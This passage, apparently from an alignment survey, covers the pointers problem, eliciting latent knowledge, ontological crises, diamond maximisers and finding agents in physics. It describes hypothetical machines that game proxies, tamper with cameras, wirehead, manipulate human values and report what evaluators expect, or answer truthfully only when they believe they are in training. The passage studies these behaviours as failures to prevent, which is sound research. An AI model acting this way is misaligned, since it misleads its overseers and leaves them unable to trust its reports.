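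Several simple candidates would probably remain, such as the amount of chlorophyll in the leaves, the share of living cells under the bark, or the chance that the tree is alive in ten years. They give similar results for the trees she sees in summer. But in January a dormant oak has no leaves and plenty of living cells, and a machine that maximises chlorophyll might try to keep it from ever going dormant. Choosing the function that best predicts the photos would be worse, because pigment on the surface of the leaves predicts them perfectly, and a machine could add pigment by painting the leaves.

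The gardener may also have been wrong to think of health as one thing. *Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021), an essay on Wentworth's problem, gives the example of depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as a hidden condition that causes its symptoms. For five yes-or-no symptoms, a model with no hidden variable needs up to 31 probabilities, one fewer than the number of possible symptom combinations. A model in which one hidden yes-or-no variable explains all the correlations needs only 11. A brain has good reason to use the smaller model even if nothing in the patient corresponds to the hidden variable. People adopt the variable for convenience and then come to care about it for its own sake.

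A machine might model all the links between the symptoms without having a variable for depression. It should be better than a person at helping, but it has to avoid aiming at "people believe that depression is cured". Falling back on the cruder human model would waste the detail in its own. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, since there may be no good translation, and he wants the machine to fail gracefully in that case.

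His alternative starts from the person who wants the help. She can ask whether, according to her own beliefs, the machine's estimates track the thing she cares about. Suppose the machine in the garden computes an index from the cells, and the gardener comes to believe that it reads "healthy" for 99 per cent of healthy trees and 2 per cent of sick ones. By her own reckoning, the index is right 98.6 per cent of the time and her judgements from photos are right 89 per cent of the time, so she has reason to trust the index over herself, as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The standard has to be agreement with the truth as she conceives of it, because an index that merely repeated her judgements would always agree with her but would still be right only 89 per cent of the time.

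Demski therefore proposes that a machine should maximise people's values using models that, according to human beliefs, track what people care about. Wentworth welcomed this in a comment and thought part of any solution would have to take this form. The proposal gives a criterion for a good map but no method for finding one. It also relies on the gardener having sound beliefs about the index, which she would have to form without being able to interpret the system's internal variables.

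### Wireheading and options that only look good

Several other problems produce similar failures, and Demski's essay tries to distinguish them. Goodhart's law is the reason they all matter, because without it a rough approximation of a person's values would be good enough.

Painting the tree only makes it look good, but a machine with a perfect model of the gardener's judgement would still choose to paint it if the target was her judgement of the photos. In Wentworth's own example, a machine shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank a world lower when they spot mass graves in the news, but in most worlds where killings happen, the pictures don't show them. The machine therefore learns that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Demski calls the missing piece amplified values, the judgements people would reach with far more time, knowledge and processing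 power. With those advantages, the gardener would dig down and look at the roots. Even if she learned biology, she would still have to decide which function of the cells to call health.

Wireheading is a fault in the machine's incentives. In what Demski calls the easy version, the machine seizes control of its own reward signal, much as Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box. The remedy is to have the machine score each plan with its current utility function before acting, so that a plan to seize the signal gets no credit for the reward it would bring. In the hard version, a machine that has learned to serve human values can also change them. For example, it might persuade a gardener that dead trees are beautiful because dead trees don't need watering.

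The pointers problem remains even when a machine has no incentive to deceive or persuade anyone and the gardener it works for has unlimited time, because its model still contains only cells and chemicals. A perfect translation of "healthy" also would not stop a machine from talking her out of wanting healthy trees. Demski does see one link between the problems, in that a poor translation could increase the machine's incentive to manipulate her.

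He also separates this problem from the problem of working out a person's values. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has shown that a person's behaviour fits too many utility functions to identify the right one, even if one prefers simple explanations. For example, someone who pursues a goal competently does the same things as someone who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst means to it. Solving that problem would give the machine the gardener's utility function in her own variables, but the machine would still need the map.

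### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a machine that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, because it needs to in order to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't show it. The task is to train a "reporter" that answers people's questions using what the predictor represents.

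The natural method is to train the reporter on questions whose answers people already know, but two very different reporters could do well at this. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the cameras. If a machine has painted the tree, the direct translator reports that the tree is painted and probably in the same state as before, and the human simulator reports that it is healthy.

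Training can favour the wrong reporter. If the gardener marks answers using only her photos, a human simulator will score 100 per cent, while a direct translator with accurate information about every tree will score only 89 per cent. If she marks only answers about trees she has dug up and examined, her marks will contain no mistakes, but both reporters will score 100 per cent, so the scores won't favour either.

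In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn both points into theorems. They define an honest answer as the value the agent thinks most probable given its observations, and a robustly capable agent as one that acts optimally however the probabilities in its environment shift. If the evaluator makes mistakes an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

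Because the second theorem is worded with "may", it rules out only a guarantee of honesty and doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. Real training methods also tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and a method that inspects the machine's internal state could favor the honest agent directly.

The theorems also do not address the pointers problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model and the true model of the environment have the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They concede that, without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model. Rewarding the machine's answers may not make it report its variable for health, and if it has no such variable, there is the separate problem that nobody has defined what the correct report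 would be.

In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach announced as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano suggests that eliciting knowledge in only the most "straightforward" cases would go much of the way towards safe deployment. In these cases, there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person. Tampering with a camera plausibly qualifies, but the question of whether a dormant oak on a new hormone counts as healthy may not.

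Nobody has published a general solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the 2021 report, now looks for mechanistic explanations of why a neural network's computation produces the behaviour it does. ARC presents this as the most promising route to the report's broader agenda. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back to lead the organisation, describes a plan to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. An explanation might reveal, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

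The plan depends on two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent.

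Other researchers work on reading or training existing language models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) searches a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for patterns that robustly indicate the truth. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a system to describe activations in ordinary language. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is, and in deployment asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could help if the model extrapolates from poor evaluators towards the truth, but it would fail if the model learned to imitate a slightly more careful human. All three methods depend on the model containing something that a person would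 recognise as the answer.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought it merged two problems, picking out the right variable in a machine's model and getting the machine to care about it. The commenter expected a capable machine to understand the English word "happiness", so anyone could pick out the right variable by talking to it. But he imagined an alien who discusses human happiness with people until both sides share the concept, and who still doesn't care about it at all. He added that what is enough to point to a concept depends on the listener. An obedient alien needs one precise sentence, while an alien that learns by reward needs well-chosen examples.

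Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the machine, people can't build a feedback signal around it until they know which variable it is or have some other way of referring to it. Suppose a machine's goal is to have its user press a button, and the user promises to press it in exchange for the design of a fusion generator. Even if the machine understands the request perfectly, a design with side effects that the user won't notice until later will still serve its goal. According to Wentworth, the alien cases share one part of the task, which is to make sure that the sentence or the examples specify the intended thing and nothing else. He agreed that getting a machine to follow a specification is a separate problem.

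Language models are real evidence that machines can learn human concepts well enough for ordinary use. A later reader thought they had settled the question, because a robot run by one will pass the butter when asked, though nobody defined butter mathematically. But every sensible reading of that request picks out the same dish, and the difficulty starts where readings that usually agree diverge, as chlorophyll and living cells do in winter. A machine that understands a request may also fail to comply with it. Christiano judges that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent and expects training to produce more powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks. The commenter's distinction therefore seems worth keeping. If a machine already has the human concept, most of the remaining work is training it to act on that concept, and the pointers problem in its pure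 form applies to the concepts it lacks or has replaced.

Another commenter denied that people have a unique set of values for a map to start from. He compared human values to a rational approximation of pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is the true one, and which is better depends on the use. Wentworth accepted that values are probably only partly ordered, meaning that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. He pointed out that a committee of agents, each with a complete utility function, can represent such a person. If the gardener can't rank shade against fruit, one member prefers shade and another prefers fruit, but both still need a map for "tree".

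This deals with gaps in the ranking but doesn't fully answer the comparison with pi, because the map may be as indefinite as the values. If chlorophyll and living cells are equally good ways to sharpen "healthy", there are two correct maps, and a careful machine would look for acts that do well on both. It would still need to explain why leaf pigment doesn't give a third correct map.

Demski objected, in a comment on the essay, that the person should have a say in the map. Suppose a machine has a perfect copy of someone's utility function but believes that the moon is made of cheese. Its plans will look foolish to that person. She would want it to start from her own prior, the probabilities she would hold before seeing any evidence, rather than combine her utilities with its beliefs. If she has good reason to trust the machine's model, a machine reasoning from her prior will come to trust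 that model too, so she loses nothing. Human beliefs are often badly wrong, so Demski meant the prior that people would endorse on reflection. The same standard would guide the machine when a person's concept has no counterpart in its model. People have stopped believing in things like ghosts before, and the machine should learn how they think one ought to deal with that.

Wentworth agreed that an ideal solution would need this. But he expects that a general method for matching variables between models exists, as long as it can report "no match" in some cases instead of a wrong answer. He expects such cases to be rare because he thinks different minds form similar abstractions. In his later work on natural latents, he tries to say when two agents' variables must match.

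A reviewer of Wentworth's essay sketched a formal version of the person's side of the map. The person has a coarse model with states such as "healthy" and "sick", a reward r for each state, and loose rules for how the states change. Each detailed hypothesis about the world has a function ι that assigns each of its states s to a coarse state, so the reward of s is r(ι(s)). The function must also respect the coarse rules. If the gardener's rules say that paint has no effect on health, then ι can't assign health by leaf colour, because painting would turn sick trees into healthy ones. A function based on living cells satisfies the rules if the cells respond to paint and water in the way she thinks health does.

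The reviewer also agreed with Demski that the machine should use the person's prior. He said it could still outperform her because it has different ways of observing and acting, including a computer that lets it consider richer hypotheses. The rules exclude leaf pigment, which matching the photos could not do, although several functions may still satisfy them. The drawback is that the coarse model never changes. However much the gardener learns about cells, she has to keep sorting trees into "healthy" and "sick" by the rules she started with.

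## Keeping a goal when the theory of the world changes

An agent that replaces its world model faces an ontological crisis if its goal was stated in terms of the old one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. In quantum mechanics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent's new model may not include them. The old utility function is then undefined for every state in the new model, and the agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan.

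An agent whose utility depends only on its percepts, like AIXI, avoids the crisis, but de Blanc wants agents with goals about the environment. He therefore looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from one model to another.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. A model consists of one transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, and a sensor matrix A with one column per state. The possible actions and sensor readings are set by the agent's body and stay the same in every model.

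Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The goal is a utility function U on the states of O₀. The method looks for a stochastic map φ, which gives each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states r that it might correspond to:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r)

If s corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, it is worth 7.

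De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are identical except for the names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. He expects the models will usually be nearly identical, because both describe the same reality and should therefore be similar.

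To measure how good a match is, he adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other. One can translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. This should be close to the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. Corresponding states should also give similar sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

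He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

This is zero when q equals the true distribution p, and it grows as q gives less probability to what actually happens. For two matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, which must be a slip. A₀φ produces probabilities of sensor readings, but φ⁻¹ takes probabilities of states. In the paper's example, the formula would require multiplying a 5 × 4 matrix by a 3 × 4 one, which is undefined. The version above follows the paper's prose, which describes the terms correctly.

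In a discussion thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why anyone should use this measure in particular, given that D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) usually differ. The asymmetry makes some sense here, because de Blanc always treats a model's own matrix as the truth and the translation as the approximation. But if a translation gives zero probability to something the other model allows, the penalty is infinite, so a single mismatch can rule out a map that is excellent everywhere else.

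### A corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it tries to walk through an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1; every other cell has utility 0.

The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

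He searched for φ by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the total. The search got stuck at several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ, in which each column shows how one of the five new cells translates into the old four:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
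| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so U∘φ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which preserves the goal of standing at the right end.

The translation also preserves the sensor predictions, because A₀φ equals A₁ up to rounding. Movement translates less well. In the new model, a step to the right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. If we translate into the old model, take the step there and translate back, we reach new cell 3 with probability only 0.283 and new cell 4 with probability 0.715. That one column adds about 1.8 bits to the total. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, since crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

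De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, which would mean that translating there and back nearly restores the original state. This is a fair description of φφ⁻¹ after correcting a misprint. The entry in its first row and third column is printed as 0.137, which makes the column add up to 1.136, but the actual product is 0.001. The description fits φ⁻¹φ less well. The end cells come back as themselves, and cells 2 and 4 do so with a probability of 0.715, but the middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276. Cells 2 and 4 are each more likely results for it. No choice of maps could make all five cells always come back as themselves. The diagonals of φ⁻¹φ and φφ⁻¹ always have the same sum, and φφ⁻¹ has only four diagonal entries, so the five probabilities of a correct return can't add up to more than 4.

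The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third cell. Then U∘φ would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to new cell 4, which is one step from the right end, as the old third cell was. But the old third cell was also two steps from the left end, and a programmer who meant that would want new cell 3, the middle one. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so a utility function on that model's states could not record which one the programmer meant.

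### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. For two models of the box with 100 cells, each with 2¹⁰⁰ states, φ alone would have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ entries. The method also does not cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors. He meant the work as a starting point, but one reader in the discussion thread thought even this was premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many unsolved philosophical problems.

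The criterion has another weakness, which shows up in the machine that watches the garden gate through a camera. Suppose its old model has two states, "oak" and "no oak", the new model adds a third, in which someone has propped a photograph of an oak in front of the lens, and nothing in the scene changes from one step to the next. If φ translated the photograph state as "no oak", the old model would predict an image of bare ground and the translation would be heavily penalized, so the best φ translates it as "oak". The photograph then gets the same utility as a real oak. If the old model also included oaks losing their leaves in autumn, the criterion would penalize translating a still photograph as "oak", but perhaps not a film.

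This problem doesn't appear in the corridor example because the two models differ only in the corridor's length. The method selects whatever behaves most like the old state, as seen through the agent's sensors, and an imitation can behave very much like the real thing.

### Making diamonds out of quarks

Human values are complicated, so researchers have looked for a simple goal that would isolate the problem. Alignment Forum's *Diamond maximizer* sets the task of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as is physically possible if it ran on an enormously powerful computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms (any nuclei with six protons) bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and utility is the total time that atoms spend bonded this way. The definition also counts a few atoms that are not in diamond, such as the central atom in each molecule of the gas neopentane.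 This is harmless because only one in five of the gas's carbon atoms counts, so a maximiser would do far better with diamond.

Finding the diamonds in the agent's model of the world is called ontology identification. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties. The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since there may be something more fundamental than quarks. Even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may be unable to find it in a model that the agent built for itself.

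Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, reaches the same problem by asking how to score an agent at making diamonds. In Hutter's framework, the full record of what happened is the history of observations and actions plus a program that computes the environment. The score is a count of carbon atoms, but no part of the program is labeled "atom". Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of our world has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, just as a model made of atoms has parts that correspond to water, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. He describes de Blanc's work as preliminary and the problem as open.

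The program could be very opaque. In one of Arbital's examples, it predicts the input to the agent's camera by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilisation has evolved and been given the job of predicting that input. The only trace of our diamonds would then be in the simulated civilisation's thoughts.

### An agent that never changes its ontology

One objection is that this problem arises only when an agent replaces its model of the world, and nobody has to build an agent that does so. If the programmers write the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, every hypothesis the agent can entertain has a utility, so no crisis occurs.

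Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis it considers is a universe of classical atoms. Each hypothesis specifies every atom's element and neighbours, so the utility function can measure diamond by counting carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

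An agent that believed in quarks but didn't care about anything made of them would behave in the same way. Let Q be the hypothesis that the universe is made of quarks. Suppose that the utility is a constant c whenever Q is true, and that no act changes the probability of Q. Then

EU(a) = P(Q) · c + P(not Q) · E[U | a, not Q]

The first part is the same for every act, so the agent chooses based only on universes without quarks, even if it gives them a probability of one in a billion.

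AIXI-atomic can at least accommodate the new evidence, because a world of atoms can contain a computer. A less flexible agent gets confused. For example, an agent might be able to conceive only of four-cell corridors in which each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing. In a five-cell corridor, every crossing takes it four moves, and it has to conclude each time that one of its steps failed. Under its model, a crossing of exactly four moves has a probability of 3 × 0.01 × 0.99³, or about 0.03, and ten in a row have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, but it has no better hypothesis. If its goal is to stand in the third cell, it will stop in the middle cell when it comes from the left and in the fourth when it comes from the right, and it will usually believe that it has stopped in the same place both times.

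So the objection is correct that such an agent never faces a crisis. Its utility function stays defined but no longer tracks what the programmers had in mind, and nothing prompts the agent to ask them about it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their causal models, sets the problem aside in a similar way. It makes utility a variable in the model and suggests that an agent can perhaps be assumed to know its own utility whatever else it observes. That may suit an agent that wants pleasure, but someone who wants diamonds still has to connect the variable to diamonds.

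A commenter on Arbital's page made a better objection, arguing that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. The goal is so simple that people are tempted to write it by hand into a fixed description of the world, which everyone agrees is a dead end. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning mechanism after a change in physics. More likely, its belief about the word's meaning would adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter still thought that getting agents to care about things in the outside world was a real problem.

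This seems right about hand-written goals, and it fits the way people learned that diamonds contain nuclei without losing track of diamonds. It doesn't cover every case, because a mechanism that learned "diamond" from pictures might have learned to recognise pictures of diamonds rather than diamonds. The problem can also arise without new physics. According to Arbital, a learning agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new laws, and any method of reading the goal off the agent's model has to keep working after that change too. The agent may have the same difficulty when it tries to ask its programmers for help, if its definition of a programmer involves carbon atoms and it can now find only quantum fields.

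Arbital suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses in a language that represents objects and causes explicitly, and then searching each new model for whatever fits a description of diamond. The description would have to mention carbon's six protons as well as its bonds, because silicon atoms also bond to four of their own kind in the same crystal pattern. The programmers would then be relying on their knowledge of the lower level again. Another idea is to define diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds, but the lamp and the lens also cause those pictures.

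### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes X's place in the utility function. In its example, people value warmth for its own sake, as something in the world and not just a feeling, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that warmth doesn't exist and mourn it, or they could accept that the moving particles are the warmth they valued all along.

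The rule is a recommendation about what to value, and no fact of physics implies it. Arbital acknowledges that consistency can't decide the matter either, because an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as coherent as one that now values moving particles. The argument, addressed to people who haven't made up their minds, is that they had no right to expect the lowest level of physics to match the concepts they were born with, so a mismatch would be a strange reason to end up valuing nothing.

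For a diamond maximiser, the rule gives a sensible start by treating a carbon atom as "really" a nucleus with six protons, and a bond as a sharing of electrons. But an agent that knows about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts. The modern definition includes it because somebody who knew about neutrons wrote it that way. Arbital compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many but not all of the parts that human brains have. Choosing a translation can thus require a moral judgement. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the puzzle of where a machine would have got its information about our values if it could learn the right translation from human answers to purely factual questions. Part of the answer may be that only the edge cases require such information, since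 any reasonable translation includes ordinary carbon.

The nearest counterpart in the new theory is sometimes the wrong one. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and had come to value the fluid. When science finds no caloric, they could look for the most similar thing in the universe, which Arbital suggests might be electricity. Arbital recommends instead going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the mistaken theory, and rescuing that. However, which thing is most similar depends on whether descriptions or behaviour are compared. Electricity resembles the description of caloric as a fluid, but caloric behaves much more like thermal energy, since both flow from hot things to cold ones. De Blanc's criterion compares behaviour rather than descriptions, so it would probably get this case right.

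It would be less useful to someone who defines goodness as whatever God commands and then stops believing in God. Arbital recommends that this person, too, go back to the moral feelings that came before the theory, but it leaves open how much explicit moral theory to keep in general. For example, Alice, who believes in private property, may be troubled to learn that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her belief never rested on a mistake about atoms, so she might reasonably keep the belief and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms.

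Heat and carbon are easy examples. *Ontological Crises* (2018) argues that writers on the subject usually pick cases where it is fairly obvious what people would want, and it presents a scenario in which the author does not know what he himself would want. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. The examples above support this. Carbon-14 requires a decision about how to treat a finer division of something real, whereas a believer in caloric has to find out what, if anything, the belief was about.

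### Ontological crises in people

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes those objects as input. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The utility function then receives a list of particles instead of coins and reports an error, and the robot crashes.

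Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and pain as if it were a label attached to a person. Our preferences take inputs of that form. A selfish person only has to treat the object labelled "self" differently from the others, but an agent whose model contains only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. We avoid the robot's fate by keeping our everyday model and consulting physics for particular questions, so nobody has to say which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it will still work if people can run huge numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

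Clear cases of people going through such a crisis are hard to find. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the loss of faith in God as an example. Dai replies that this is a mild change at most, because a world of people and matter is the old world with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter points out that a small change in ontology can still transform behaviour. If someone cares about avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, they will choose whichever act makes it least likely, and their other preferences will only break exact ties. If they stop believing in God, those other preferences will decide everything they do.

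Another commenter argued that our preferences already apply to the physical world, because the world produces our mental maps and our maps produce our judgements. Combining these steps gives a function from the world to values, with no translation needed. But this function gives a painted tree the same value as a healthy one whenever both trees produce the same map, which is the mistake the gardener wanted her machine to avoid.

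Dai thinks there may be no acceptable translation. Evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to get from them to physics, and many people dislike arbitrariness in morals. One reply was that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. The goal of standing in the third cell is a small example, since the middle cell and the fourth are both defensible translations. This reply is only partly reassuring, because someone who refuses to make arbitrary moral choices has no reason to choose one cell over the other.

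## Finding agents and their goals inside a physical system

De Blanc's agent has an explicit world model and utility function, but a biologist can't read either directly off a bacterium. Finding agents given only a low-level physics simulation would require a function that takes the simulation's sequence of microstates and returns which agents it contains, where they are, what they believe and what they want.

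In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth starts with an easier problem than finding agents. He asks for a function that detects whether a simulation contains something that robustly copies itself, such as a bacterium, and locates it. Ideally, the definition behind the function would also let people derive general properties of self-copying things and check them against intuition.

### What counts as a copy

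A strict definition of a copy would require every atom to have the same relative position as in the original. By this standard, a bacterium isn't a copy of itself a moment earlier, because the water molecules inside it never stop moving. We could allow some misplaced atoms, but if we allow too many, random arrangements will count as copies. In a randomly filled version of the 100-cell box, a block of ten cells has about a 0.1 per cent chance of matching a given pattern exactly, but a 17 per cent chance if we allow up to three wrong cells.

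Comparing cells atom by atom can also rank candidate copies in the wrong order. Nearly every water molecule in a daughter cell is in a different place from its counterpart in the mother cell. Suppose a simulator duplicates the mother cell atom by atom and then scrambles one essential gene. This copy matches the mother cell far better than the living daughter cell does, but it can't divide. A useful definition of a copy has to weigh differences by what they affect, which requires variables such as "gene" and "membrane".

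The word "makes" adds another requirement. Two coins from the same mint are excellent copies, but neither made the other. To credit a bacterium with making its daughter, the function has to establish that the daughter exists because of that bacterium, which requires tracking the bacterium through time. The cell keeps exchanging atoms with the pond, so the function has to track a pattern rather than a fixed list of atoms, and someone has to specify which changes the pattern can undergo and still count as the same one.

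Wentworth suggests asking instead which structures a wide variety of minds would model as things that copy themselves. He hopes that a future theorem will establish what such minds recognise as "things", and that researchers could test the answer by looking inside trained neural networks. Until someone proves the theorem, his proposal only replaces one undefined notion with another.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

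If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of *E. coli*, the bacteria soon gather around it. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth explains how. Each cell keeps a chemical record of whether the sugar around it has been increasing. If it has, the cell keeps swimming, and if the sugar has been decreasing, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. When the concentration stays constant, the record drifts back to its baseline, so the cell responds to changes in concentration rather than to the amount of sugar. At this scale the measurements are extremely noisy, and the cell needs to track the trend over time.

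Biologists describe the cell as collecting information, keeping an internal model and making decisions. Their equations describe chemical concentrations and how they change, and no term is labelled as a belief or a goal. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes, so a full set of equations would be huge, and a person could run it on a computer without understanding what the cell is doing. Wentworth wants a way to derive the biologists' description from the equations.

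One of the simplest world models to look for is naive Bayes, in which a single hidden cause θ explains several readings that are independent once θ is known. The one-variable model of depression has this form. Each reading shifts the odds of θ by its own amount, so the logarithm of the odds is a sum:

ln odds(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) = c + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ)

Suppose the readings x put a system into an internal state f(x). The system contains a naive Bayes model if some function G decodes that state into the right odds for every possible set of readings:

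G(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = c + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ)

Suppose two smoke detectors are connected to a dial that shows how many are sounding. Let c be the log odds of a fire when both are silent, and let each alarm add w. Then G(0) = c, G(1) = c + w and G(2) = c + 2w, so the dial contains a naive Bayes model. Suppose instead that the detectors are connected to a lamp that lights only when exactly one is sounding. The lamp is off for both zero and two alarms, so the two alarms together must add nothing. It is on whichever detector sounds alone, so both alarms must add the same amount. The equation therefore holds only if each alarm provides no evidence of a fire, so the lamp contains no useful model of this kind.

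So the criterion excludes some systems, but it doesn't determine which model a passing system contains, because every choice of c and w works for the dial. Suppose the odds of a fire are 1 to 99 when both detectors are silent. If each alarm multiplies the odds by 10, a reading of 2 means a fire is about 50 per cent likely. If each alarm doubles the odds, the same reading means about 4 per cent. The wiring also doesn't determine whether θ is a fire or burnt toast.

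Wentworth tried a search of this kind on equations that researchers had fitted to experimental data on chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria along a chemical gradient. The conditions for a match were linear, which made the search practical, but the problem was extremely unstable numerically. He concluded that the match was very underspecified. These two problems are related, as a pair of simple equations shows. If x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001, then x and y are both 1. If the last number is 2.002, x is 0 and y is 2. The two equations carry almost the same information, so changing that number by 0.05 per cent completely changes the answer.

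Wentworth calls the test a very simplified toy version and gives no figures for it, so it is weak evidence about bacteria. The dial example suggests that better data alone wouldn't have been enough, since the dial's wiring is known perfectly and the model is still ambiguous. Wentworth thinks the definition left out constraints that people rely on when they see something as an agent. One possible constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its environment. Another is that only some structures count as things, and agents are presumably among them.

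These constraints would help with the dial. If θ has to be fire and the model has to be roughly accurate, records of past fires and alarms determine both c and w. But this requires a variable for fire in the description of the house. It also makes false beliefs hard to detect, because the search assumes the system's beliefs are roughly accurate.

Even the assumption of near-optimal inference is doubtful for *E. coli*. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) describes work by Henry Mattingly and colleagues, who argue that the cells waste most of their sensory information and fall far short of the physical limits that Berg and Purcell worked out. A search that assumes near-optimal inference about sugar could therefore miss the cell's model or find the wrong one.

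### Three explanations of one policy

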